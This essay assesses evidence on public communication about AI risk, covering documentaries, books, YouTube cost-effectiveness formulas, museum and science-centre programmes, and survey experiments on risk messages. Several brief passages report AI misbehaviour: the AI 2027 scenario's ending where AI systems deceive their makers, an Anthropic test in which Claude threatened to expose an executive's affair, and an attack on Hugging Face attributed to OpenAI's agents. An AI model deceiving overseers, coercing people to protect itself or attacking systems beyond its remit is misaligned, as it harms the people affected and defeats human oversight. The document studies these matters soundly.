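Case reports and audience counts are good evidence of reach, because cinemas have to account for every ticket and YouTube logs every minute watched, but they are poor evidence of effect. A ticket sale doesn't show what the viewer thought afterwards. Feedback forms tend to come from people who stayed to the end and felt like helping. The organisation writing the report usually wants money for its next project, and organisers seldom write up events that failed.

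### The AI Doc

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, was about to become a father, and the film follows him as he asks what kind of world his son will live in. He talks to people who expect a catastrophe, then to people who expect AI to cure diseases, and finally to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who don't reassure him. According to Screen Anarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026), Elon Musk agreed to take part but didn't appear, and Mark Zuckerberg didn't reply. Roher decides that AI will be both wonderful and terrible, which is what he means by "apocaloptimist".

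Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who appear in the film and run a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology, said in a podcast that AI needed its own *The Day After* (Center for Humane Technology, *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, 2026). Harris credited the 1983 film with crystallising a mass movement against nuclear weapons, although the surveys at the time found no new movement.

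On the same podcast, the producer Daniel Kwan said nuclear war has one obvious worst case that a director can film, while AI could go wrong in so many ways that "you could make a million movies". The team therefore built the documentary around expectant parents. They also assumed that the audience knew nothing about AI. One producer tested the film on his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, and reported that his father understood it.

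Harris told the Associated Press, in WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026), that if 99% of people understood the basics of what was going on, they would say it didn't sound good. This is the deficit model again, and he expects people who learn more to be alarmed. On the podcast he described a different aim, which he called common knowledge. Someone who worries about AI may say nothing because she thinks her friends don't worry, and a film everybody has seen could show her that they do. Researchers could test this by asking viewers how worried they think other people are, but nobody seems to have asked this film's audience.

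Few people saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema. It took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 over two weeks, from 786 cinemas, according to The Numbers' box-office page for the film. At about $12 a ticket, the two-week total represents a little over 100,000 people, or roughly a thousandth of the audience of *The Day After*. Cinemas sold an average of about 70 tickets each over the opening weekend. Harris had hoped for another *An Inconvenient Truth*, which took about $24 million in American cinemas in 2006.

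Documentaries have struggled in cinemas since streaming services began buying them. But The A.V. Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history* (2026) reports that a documentary about Elizabeth Holmes, the convicted founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, took just over $15 million in its opening weekend on 855 screens, barely more screens than *The AI Doc* had. The article calls that success a fluke, because the film had a notorious subject and a well-known comedian as co-director. Still, the film's success suggests that the weak market explains only part of *The AI Doc*'s small audience.

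Box-office figures leave out people who saw the film without buying a cinema ticket. Hop Film's *The AI Doc* lists a May 2026 showing at Dartmouth College as free and unticketed, so it added nothing to the takings. The film also went to the streaming service Peacock that month and to Netflix on 15 September. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that hundreds of millions of people "can now see" it. That figure counts everyone with access to the film, whether or not they watched it. Hours of viewing, which Netflix released for *Don't Look Up*, would be a much better measure.

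Most critics liked *The AI Doc*. On Rotten Tomatoes in August 2026, 88% of 56 critics' reviews were favourable, as were 86% of about 100 ratings from people who had bought tickets. Critics disagreed mostly about the film's even-handedness. Screen Anarchy's critic found that the approach could seem "frustratingly noncommittal" but thought it reflected real uncertainty. The New York Times review, as summarised by the Greek magazine LiFO, found that the film confused the subject more than it clarified it. A review quoted on the technology news site Slashdot complained of a "play-dumb cartoon" that took far too long to reach the politics and the money. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found little new in the film but added that people who know the industry were not its main audience.

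The team had tried to keep party politics out of the film, with mixed success. In *What Are the Odds?*, published on the conservative site RedState, Becker (2026) called it an "AI Doomer Doc" and pointed out that it arrived on Netflix just as a bill for an AI "kill switch" came before the Senate. One article doesn't show that conservatives in general saw the film this way.

No before-and-after survey of the film's audience appears to exist, and one would be hard to interpret now because the film's effect would be difficult to separate from that of other AI news. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview with Roher and Harris, noted that hacks and other incidents involving AI had caused further alarm since the release. Someone who watched the film on Netflix in September had probably also heard about the attack on Hugging Face in July.

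The makers could still measure what people did next. The Center for Humane Technology's page for *The AI Doc* offers viewers a discussion guide and invites them to join a campaign called the Human Movement. Counting the people who joined through that page would at least show how many acted, though some would already have been looking for a campaign to join before they saw the film.

A second documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, played at the Tribeca festival in June 2026. Weitzman (2026), reviewing it for TheWrap, found it enlightening and anxiety-provoking.

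### Slaughterbots and the diplomats

The Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes, in November 2017. In it, an executive on a stage presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries enough explosive to kill one person. News reports then show swarms of the drones murdering senators and students, and nobody can say who sent them. At the end, Russell tells viewers that parts of the technology already exist and that there is still time to ban it.

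Campaigners showed the film in Geneva that month to diplomats meeting to discuss autonomous weapons. It also spread quickly online, and *Slaughterbots*, its sequel and the institute's films about nuclear war have since had millions of views. The online post that called for an AI blockbuster credited *Slaughterbots* with leading to regulation.

The dates don't support this, because the debate was already under way when the campaigners brought their film to it. Governments had held informal talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. In December 2016, eleven months before the film came out, they decided to set up the formal group of experts whose first meeting the diplomats were attending.

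The film could still have influenced what happened next, but progress was slow. The Geneva group adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly for a resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons. By then seven years had passed without a treaty, mainly because the group works by consensus and several military powers, including Russia, did not want a ban.

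A historian would need evidence such as a diplomat's cable mentioning the film, or a change in a country's instructions to its diplomats soon after the screening, to connect the film to any of these steps. Nobody seems to have published such evidence. A survey experiment could show whether *Slaughterbots* changes ordinary viewers' minds, but it would be weak evidence about diplomats, who speak for their governments regardless of their own feelings.

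The film provoked an argument among specialists. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected in an engineering magazine that nets and jammers can stop small drones and that governments have good reasons to keep such weapons from terrorists. Russell and his colleagues replied that governments had not kept other small weapons out of terrorists' hands. Both sides discussed arms control in much more detail than the film could, and the film's wide audience may have prompted them to write.

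### A bestseller and a forecast

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades. They argue that companies can't choose what goals their AI systems end up with after training, and that a system much more capable than people would kill everyone in pursuing goals nobody chose. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system.

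The book entered the New York Times bestseller list in its first week, which is real reach for an argument that had mostly circulated on internet forums. But the list is a crude measure, because it ranks a book against its rivals in a particular week and does not show how many copies were sold. Advance orders usually count towards the first week, so the authors had asked their supporters to order early. Some buyers must therefore have agreed with the book before it was printed.

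Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry recommended the book. The Guardian's reviewer found the argument clear but its conclusion hard to accept, while New Scientist's rejected the thesis outright. Reviews and the title itself also spread the book's claim to people who never read it, though the title doesn't give the reasons behind it. There is little evidence of what readers thought of the book, apart from a survey at a Harvard event about it, which the section on public talks describes.

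Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* free online in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company automates its own research and races a Chinese rival. In one of the two endings, the AI systems deceive their makers and eventually kill everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

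A free website has no sales figures, and visit counts don't distinguish people who read the whole scenario from those who stopped after a paragraph. But the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States might pause if AI became dangerous, Vance worried that China would continue anyway.

*AI 2027* probably reached far more people as a video than as text. AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, released the dramatised version that summer. It cost about $126,000, including salaries, and had about 4.5 million views by September 2025. Many viewers will have stopped watching early, so views aren't directly comparable with cinema tickets, but even a twentieth of that figure is twice *The AI Doc*'s likely cinema audience.

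### What a minute of attention costs

The cost of the AI in Context video comes from an attempt to work out which online videos give donors the best value. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how many minutes people had spent watching each of several channels and podcasts, and what these had cost to make. They then adjusted the minutes for quality:

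quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, where 1 is the value of a random person from anywhere in the world. Qf is how well and how fully the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a British explainer of AI safety. Qm, which ranges from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches what the rater wants people to hear. Dividing the result by the cost gives the quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

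For example, Abramovitch estimated that Miles's own channel cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, and was watched for 31.6 million minutes, which makes 31.6 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles a combined quality weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Michael Trazzi, who posts clips of interviews about AI on TikTok, received a combined weight of 0.1. He objected in the comments and gave his actual viewing figure, 4.15 million minutes. Abramovitch thought Trazzi's time was worth $26,000, which works out to about 160 minutes per dollar before weighting. Which of the two channels ranks higher depends on the weights.

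| Quality weights | Miles, minutes per dollar | Trazzi on TikTok, minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 160 |
| Abramovitch's: 12 for Miles, 0.1 for Trazzi | 379 | 16 |
| 12 for Miles, and Trazzi's own estimate of 1 for himself | 379 | 160 |
| 4 for Miles, 1 for Trazzi | 126 | 160 |

The 4 in the last row is Abramovitch's rating for the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. Trazzi thought it odd to rate Miles's audience three times as highly. Abramovitch had asked about fifty people who they thought of as AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of him. But most of these people were at a San Francisco venue and a weekly social event, and Abramovitch accepted that this biased the sample towards people in AI safety. The answers are decent evidence that Miles recruits researchers, but they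 provide very little information about the wider public.

The figures that look objective were also unreliable. The analysis credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel. Trazzi counted about a million for the podcast itself and about 12 million for three films about killer drones and nuclear war. Miles reported that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, a total he got by asking an AI research tool. He also estimated that people had spent 144 million minutes watching him, including his appearances on Computerphile, a larger channel about computing. On those figures, a dollar bought 479 minutes, or about 5,700 after weighting, which is fifteen times the original estimate. This is surely too high, because it leaves out Miles's unpaid work and whatever Computerphile spent.

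Other commenters questioned whether minutes are the right unit. One would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour. The formula scores the second option higher, at 240 million minutes to 200 million. If the first minute someone hears about AI risk matters more than the hundredth, the formula undervalues short videos. Abramovitch replied that nobody takes action because of a one-minute clip. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel called AI Species, added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos than for long ones. Advertisers have money at stake, but the prices they pay reflect viewers' readiness to shop, rather than a video's effect on how they think or act about AI risk.

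The audience weight also conflicts with any aim of widening the discussion. Abramovitch wrote that he cared more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. That preference is reasonable for someone recruiting researchers. A donor who wants a wider range of people to take part in decisions about AI might weight the developer more heavily, and would then get a different ranking from the same data.

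These numbers are already in use. Chen runs Manifund, a funding site that has paid for some of the videos, and he wrote that it might fund more. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises twenty places for video-makers on the grounds that each dollar yields about 120 minutes of viewing. Abramovitch calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar. That is a poor way to reach many people, but whoever paid the viewers could choose them at random and question them afterwards.

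In the same comments, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that places articles about AI in newspapers, made a more ambitious estimate. In the group's own surveys, an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI threatened humanity after seeing a piece of its media work. He combined this with readership figures to estimate that the work had changed 1.8 million people's minds. But the survey rate may not apply to everyone who buys a newspaper, because most buyers skip most of the articles, while survey participants were shown the piece. He acknowledged that the readership figures were probably too high.

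### Works that people take part in

Museums and artists can let people experience a real or imagined AI system instead of hearing about it. The Misalignment Museum opened in San Francisco in March 2023 with the joking premise that an AI has wiped out most of humanity, regrets it, and has built a memorial with an apology to the visitor at the entrance. Visitors walk around a sculpture of two embracing figures made of paperclips, a reference to Bostrom's paperclip machine. They can also listen to an endless conversation between artificial copies of the voices of the film director Werner Herzog and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek.

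Journalists from several countries covered the museum, so it reached many more people than it could hold. It doesn't appear to have published any study of its visitors. Many of the people who build AI live in San Francisco, so much of the museum's audience may have known what the paperclips meant.

*ImageNet Roulette* (2019), by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, showed people a present-day harm. Visitors to their website or their exhibition in Milan gave the software a photograph of a face, and it drew a box around the face and attached a label. The labels came from ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures that researchers had used for a decade to train image-recognition software. Its categories for people included insults and racial slurs. Some visitors were amused by their labels, but others, particularly people with darker skin, got offensive ones and posted them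 on social media.

Within days of the website becoming popular, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. No other artwork about AI has been followed so closely by such a clear change. But the team said it had been working on the problem for about a year, and it had already stopped public downloads of the full collection that January. The artwork probably didn't give the researchers the idea, but it may have affected when they made the announcement, and it certainly affected how many people heard about it.

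Theatre reaches fewer people. *Doomers*, a 2025 play by Matthew Gasda, is set on the night an AI company's board dismisses its chief executive, much as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Small venues staged it in New York and in San Francisco, where many people could recognise the characters.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game that researchers with links to Cambridge designed for people who make or influence policy. Teams of players act as governments and AI companies. In each round, which covers a couple of years, they decide how much to spend on new capabilities and on safety, negotiate with each other, and sometimes act in secret. The organisers work out the consequences, partly by rolling dice. A game can end with safe and useful AI, a war, or a catastrophe.

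After 43 games, the organisers reported that teams tended to race each other and found it hard to cooperate, even when the players said beforehand that they wanted to. Some of the racing may come from the game's rules, which the organisers wrote. We can't tell from these games whether officials who have played act differently at work. Most of the players are also the kind of people who would attend a policy workshop anyway.

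### Cafés, interactive film and science centres

Some organisers hold small events where people can talk back. Academics at Auburn University in Alabama have run AI cafés, informal gatherings where they discuss AI with students and local residents. The format comes from the science café, which began in the 1990s. A café can hold only a few dozen people, but the organisers learn what worries them, which they couldn't learn from view counts. The only evidence is the organisers' impressions, so it is unclear whether the people who came were typical of the town or whether their views changed.

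An interactive film might reach as widely as an ordinary video and also record what viewers learn. Martin Percy, who describes himself as a London-based director of interactive film, made *AI Basics*, a participatory documentary that asks its viewers questions. Commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's analysis, Percy argued that without such a record funders are "just measuring views" and not effectiveness. If the film asked the same questions at the start and the end, he could measure how each audience's answers changed, at almost no extra cost.

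In a randomised trial in British schools, pupils who used Percy's earlier film *Lifesaver*, which teaches viewers to help someone whose heart has stopped, learned several parts of resuscitation about as well as pupils who had a face-to-face lesson. There is no comparable trial of *AI Basics*, and one would be harder to design because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas instructors agree on how to do chest compressions. A test could measure what viewers know, but not whether they worry the right amount.

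The largest hands-on programme is Britain's 'Demystifying AI'. In the Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *Over 70,000 people explore artificial intelligence through national 'Demystifying AI' programme* (2026), the organisers report that 70,021 people took part at 15 science centres and museums between January and April 2026. Children in Dundee trained software to recognise cats, visitors in Newcastle looked for bias in AI-generated pictures, and those in Bristol explored a large textile map of hidden uses of AI in their city. Altogether, 184 researchers and other AI professionals helped.

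The programme tried harder than most to attract people who wouldn't normally come. Centres paid for transport, ran quieter sessions for neurodivergent visitors and took activities out to community groups. The organisers don't say how many people these efforts reached, so we can't judge how broad the audience was. The total is large for a programme of this kind and not far short of the number who paid to see *The AI Doc*, but many participants were schoolchildren, who may not have chosen to attend.

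The evidence on attitudes is much thinner. Only three of the 15 centres supplied survey answers from before the events. Upton (2026), the programme's manager, reports in *What's the secret to more meaningful conversations about AI?* that the share of people who saw a public benefit in AI rose from 52% to 68%, and that "negative perceptions" fell from 32% to 10% (11% on the association's own page). Neither account gives the number of respondents or makes clear whether the same people answered both times. If each survey had 50 respondents, chance alone could produce a rise of 16 points. There was also no comparison group, and people who have just enjoyed a free activity tend to answer favourably when staff hand them a survey.

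A fall in disagreement also doesn't mean that people became less worried. The association asked people whether they could see how AI is used for the public benefit or could benefit their community or family. Someone can agree with both statements and still fear losing their job, or fear that AI will escape human control.

Upton and the programme's funder, UKRI, nevertheless treat the more positive answers as a success. A UKRI official hoped that such events would help the government and businesses encourage people to adopt AI. Harris hopes that people who learn the basics will be alarmed. Both expect people who understand AI to agree with them, and each chose what to teach the public. Families in Britain met local scientists who use AI to monitor wildlife, while Roher's audience heard from researchers who doubt that their children will finish school.

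Upton also reports that 75% of participants said they understood AI's strengths and limitations better. Campaigners and science centres could both accept understanding as an aim, but these participants were judging their own progress. A short quiz before and after the visit would have been a better test. Staff had expected visitors to ask about ChatGPT and everyday life, but found that they were often more curious about what AI does in science. This was the most interesting result, though nobody had planned to measure it. One teacher reported that pupils carried on arguing about AI's use in war back at school.

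## Experiments and focus groups on messages about AI risk

Researchers can test a warning about AI by having people read it and questioning them straight afterwards, which is a more direct test than ticket sales or view counts. Since 2024, some teams have run survey experiments, others have asked people to choose between messages, and a market research firm has held focus groups. They tested headlines, articles, scripts and single sentences, mostly on people paid to answer online surveys.

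Researchers wanted to know, among other things, whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the problems AI already causes.

### The distraction argument

"Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings in investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted everyone to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

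Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned these complaints into a formal argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
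- Politicians concentrate their legislation on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about whether they are.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt them. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and charities signed the 2023 statement on extinction too. (One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.)

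The reply about executives is the weakest of these, because a list of signatories doesn't show whom ministers listen to. *Big bang, low bar*, which answers the *Nature* editorial, notes that people were discussing existential risk in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. That is evidence that the subject got officials' attention, but not that it displaced other subjects.

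Survey researchers can't observe ministers' priorities, so they have tested a narrower version of the argument, about ordinary people. If people have a limited capacity for worry, those who have just read about extinction should take bias and job losses less seriously than those who haven't.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Each time, they randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten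 them in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

Participants then rated various outcomes on whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the same question, it rose by 0.31, which could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their results to allow for the few that would look convincing by luck.

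The results for present harms were less tidy:

| Rating of present harms after headlines about catastrophe | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18, clear evidence | Up 0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, could be chance | Up 0.07, could be chance |
| Significance if they happened (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, could be chance |

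The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. After adjustment it had a P value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence is against any large distraction effect on individuals but can't exclude a small one, so the paper's title slightly overstates the finding.

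People also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read, and thought AI was more capable of causing present harms. But they rated the two as about equally significant. This is strange if they understood the question as researchers do, since human extinction would surely be more significant than biased software. Many participants may have been rating how seriously they took each subject. None of the three questions directly measured how worried they were.

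In the University of Zurich's press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. That is a fair summary of the experiments, but they did not test whether the two topics compete for space and time, which is what many of the critics are worried about. Participants who read five headlines about extinction were compared with a control group that read nothing, so they gave up no chance to read about bias. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may take the space of one about bias, and a parliamentary committee's time is also limited.

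*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could test this by counting news articles and parliamentary questions about biased software before and after a major warning about extinction, though they would need to account for other news at the time.

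### Longer readings

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans with no training in computer science and paid them $16.50 each to answer questions before and after reading a several-page packet of three articles. The whole task took 38 minutes on average. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong.

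One packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", was about catastrophic risk, and 97 people read it carefully enough to be counted. It contained part of a research paper on how AI could cause catastrophes, a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by Anthropic on tests of its own and other companies' models. In one simulated test, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

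Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the packet changed people's answers ÷ probability of the data if it didn't

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data were ten times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. A factor near 1 means the data barely favor either possibility. Inverting the ratio gives the evidence for no effect, which an ordinary significance test can't provide.

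| Readers' views after the packet on catastrophic risk | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is less positive | 147,324 for a change |
| Testing AI for safety is less effective | 37 for a change |
| Humans may lose control of AI | Inconclusive |
| AI will replace human workers (combined score) | 7 for no change |
| Users are responsible for harm | 5 for no change |
| Developers are responsible for harm | 3 for no change |

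The Bayes factor of 147,324 is very strong evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure how large the change was. With enough participants, even a small shift can produce a very large Bayes factor.

The researchers compared readers' answers before and after this packet, without a control group. That was a reasonable way to check whether a single session could change anyone's answers, but it is less satisfactory as a measure of the packet's effect. News was unlikely to interfere in 38 minutes, but people who answer a question, read three alarming articles and then answer it again can guess what the researchers expect.

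The result on safety testing has a further weakness. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked one set of questions about testing before the packet and a different set afterwards, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tend to draw gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the packet had no effect. The questions about loss of control also changed, which may partly explain why that result was inconclusive even though the packet covered the subject at length. A better comparison would be with the 718 other people who answered the same questions before and after reading neutral articles. The researchers have published the data, so anyone can check whether the answers of people who read the alarming packet changed more.

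Those 718 people took part in the main experiment, which tested the effect of wording. Critics have long complained that words like "think" and "decide" make AI seem more capable and more frightening than it is, so the researchers wrote two versions of each neutral packet. In one, they wrote that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, they referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". When they combined the packets on language models with those on recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no effect of wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

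What a text claims about AI seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, at least in one sitting. The researchers accept that years of such language could have an effect. Readers of the packet on catastrophic risk also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor was only 2.7, which most statisticians would call weak.

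Another survey experiment, which they cite as a reason to expect alarming material to work, had a proper control group. In May 2024, the researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI and others a matching article on its risks. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The analysis included answers from about 3,000 people.

On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, education and other areas of life by 0.8 points. The article on benefits raised them by half as much. Reading about the risks also reduced support for developing AI, by 0.67 points, and slightly reduced trust in science. It increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. Similarly, research on *The Day After* found that viewers' feelings changed more readily than their views on policy.

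The article on risks was mostly about everyday matters, such as pupils never learning to write properly and spending more time with devices than with teachers. The experiment therefore shows that a short article about ordinary harms can make people more negative about AI, but not whether one about extinction would have a stronger or weaker effect. The measured effects may also be slightly too large. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but couldn't do the same for the control group, which had no article to read. The people left in the article groups were probably more patient and attentive than those in the control group.

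*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found that a single sentence about AI's risks or benefits had little effect on support for developing it. Support was 55% among people told that AI could "spell the end of humanity", 59% among those told it could solve many of the world's problems, and 58% among those who read neither sentence. Showing some participants pictures of menacing AIs from films also made no difference. Newspapers that illustrate AI stories with the Terminator may therefore not be frightening readers, though the practice may annoy scientists.

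### Jobs, children and extinction

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the best and worst of four randomly picked messages each time.

The paper describes this choice in two ways. In one place, it says people chose the messages they found most and least compelling. In another, it says the survey identified which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. These differ, since someone can find a message about lost jobs compelling and never sign anything. The test didn't give anyone a petition to sign, so it didn't measure whether people would actually sign one.

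In the simplest way of scoring such a test, each message gets

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose one as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times (invented numbers), its score would be (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500, or 0.17. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the gains and losses across all 18 messages cancel out. Some messages would therefore get positive scores and others negative scores whether all 18 were highly persuasive or none persuaded anyone.

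People preferred the messages about jobs, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. The messages about weapons did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did badly, and those about existential risk came last. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could strongly affect its ranking. The average for mental health was lowered by one line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real.

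In Trippenbach and colleagues' results, existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other demographic groups. Their abstract slightly overstates this by saying it did worst in every group.

The researchers expect warnings of extinction to fail partly because people avoid reminders of their own death, but other results from the same test count against this. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better than messages about inequality, which had no obvious connection with death. In the researchers' focus groups, people who worried about children kept mentioning two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots, so thoughts of death didn't put them off that subject. The existential headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also made people think catastrophe more possible, which should not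 have happened if they were shutting out the message.

Another of their reasons fits better. They suggest that people engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and use this to explain why *The Day After* could hold an audience in 1983, when many people remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their psychological account. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly attribute the low score to a lack of immediate personal stakes. If this explanation is right, how familiar a danger is matters more than how deadly it is. People may also have found the messages about extinction hard to believe, but this test didn't ask whether they thought the messages were true. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary a danger's deadliness and familiarity independently.

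Even jobs, the winning theme, may not mobilise people in the way a campaign wants. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, so a message about jobs might lead them to sign up for an evening course.

For people whose main concern is extinction, the case for talking about jobs and children also depends on which policies result. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. A campaign could win such limits without reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

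### Company leaders and a real incident

The market research firm Engagious looked for a way to make catastrophic risk believable. In July and August 2026 it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these "dial tests", participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises the results.

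In the first round, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, both liberals and conservatives now found the danger plausible.

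Several things differed between the rounds, however:

| | First round, July | Second round, August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from three company leaders | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Science fiction | Not openly mentioned | The script admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood |
| Complaint about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanising |
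| Events outside the room | The full extent of the attack not yet public | More details had come out |

The incident is the most likely reason for the change, because it supplied the evidence that the earlier script lacked. Admitting that a story sounds like a film may also make people less resistant if they were about to say so themselves. Engagious suggests that it may also have given participants a familiar reference point, since the account of the attack prompted them to mention *2001*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. The complaint that AI makes people dumber had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, and people may be more receptive to the rest of a script once an irritating claim is removed.

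The summary contains no scores and doesn't say how many people took part. Engagious's groups can be very small. NPR's *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready to back Democrats* (2026) describes two that the firm ran with a partner in May, with a total of 12 voters, and notes that the numbers are not statistically significant. Focus groups of that size can reveal arguments and objections, but they can't show how common they are.

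Engagious also doesn't name a client, and nobody seems to have said publicly who paid for the work. The scripts suggest that it was somebody who wants regulation. They end by calling for six measures:

- government testing of AI systems
- compulsory reports of incidents
- a "kill switch"
- tighter export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass their own laws
- more local say over data centres

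People in the first round supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is the most useful finding for such a client. If this holds in larger samples, campaigners may not need to persuade the public about extinction risk before asking for laws to reduce it. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits America placed on itself, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

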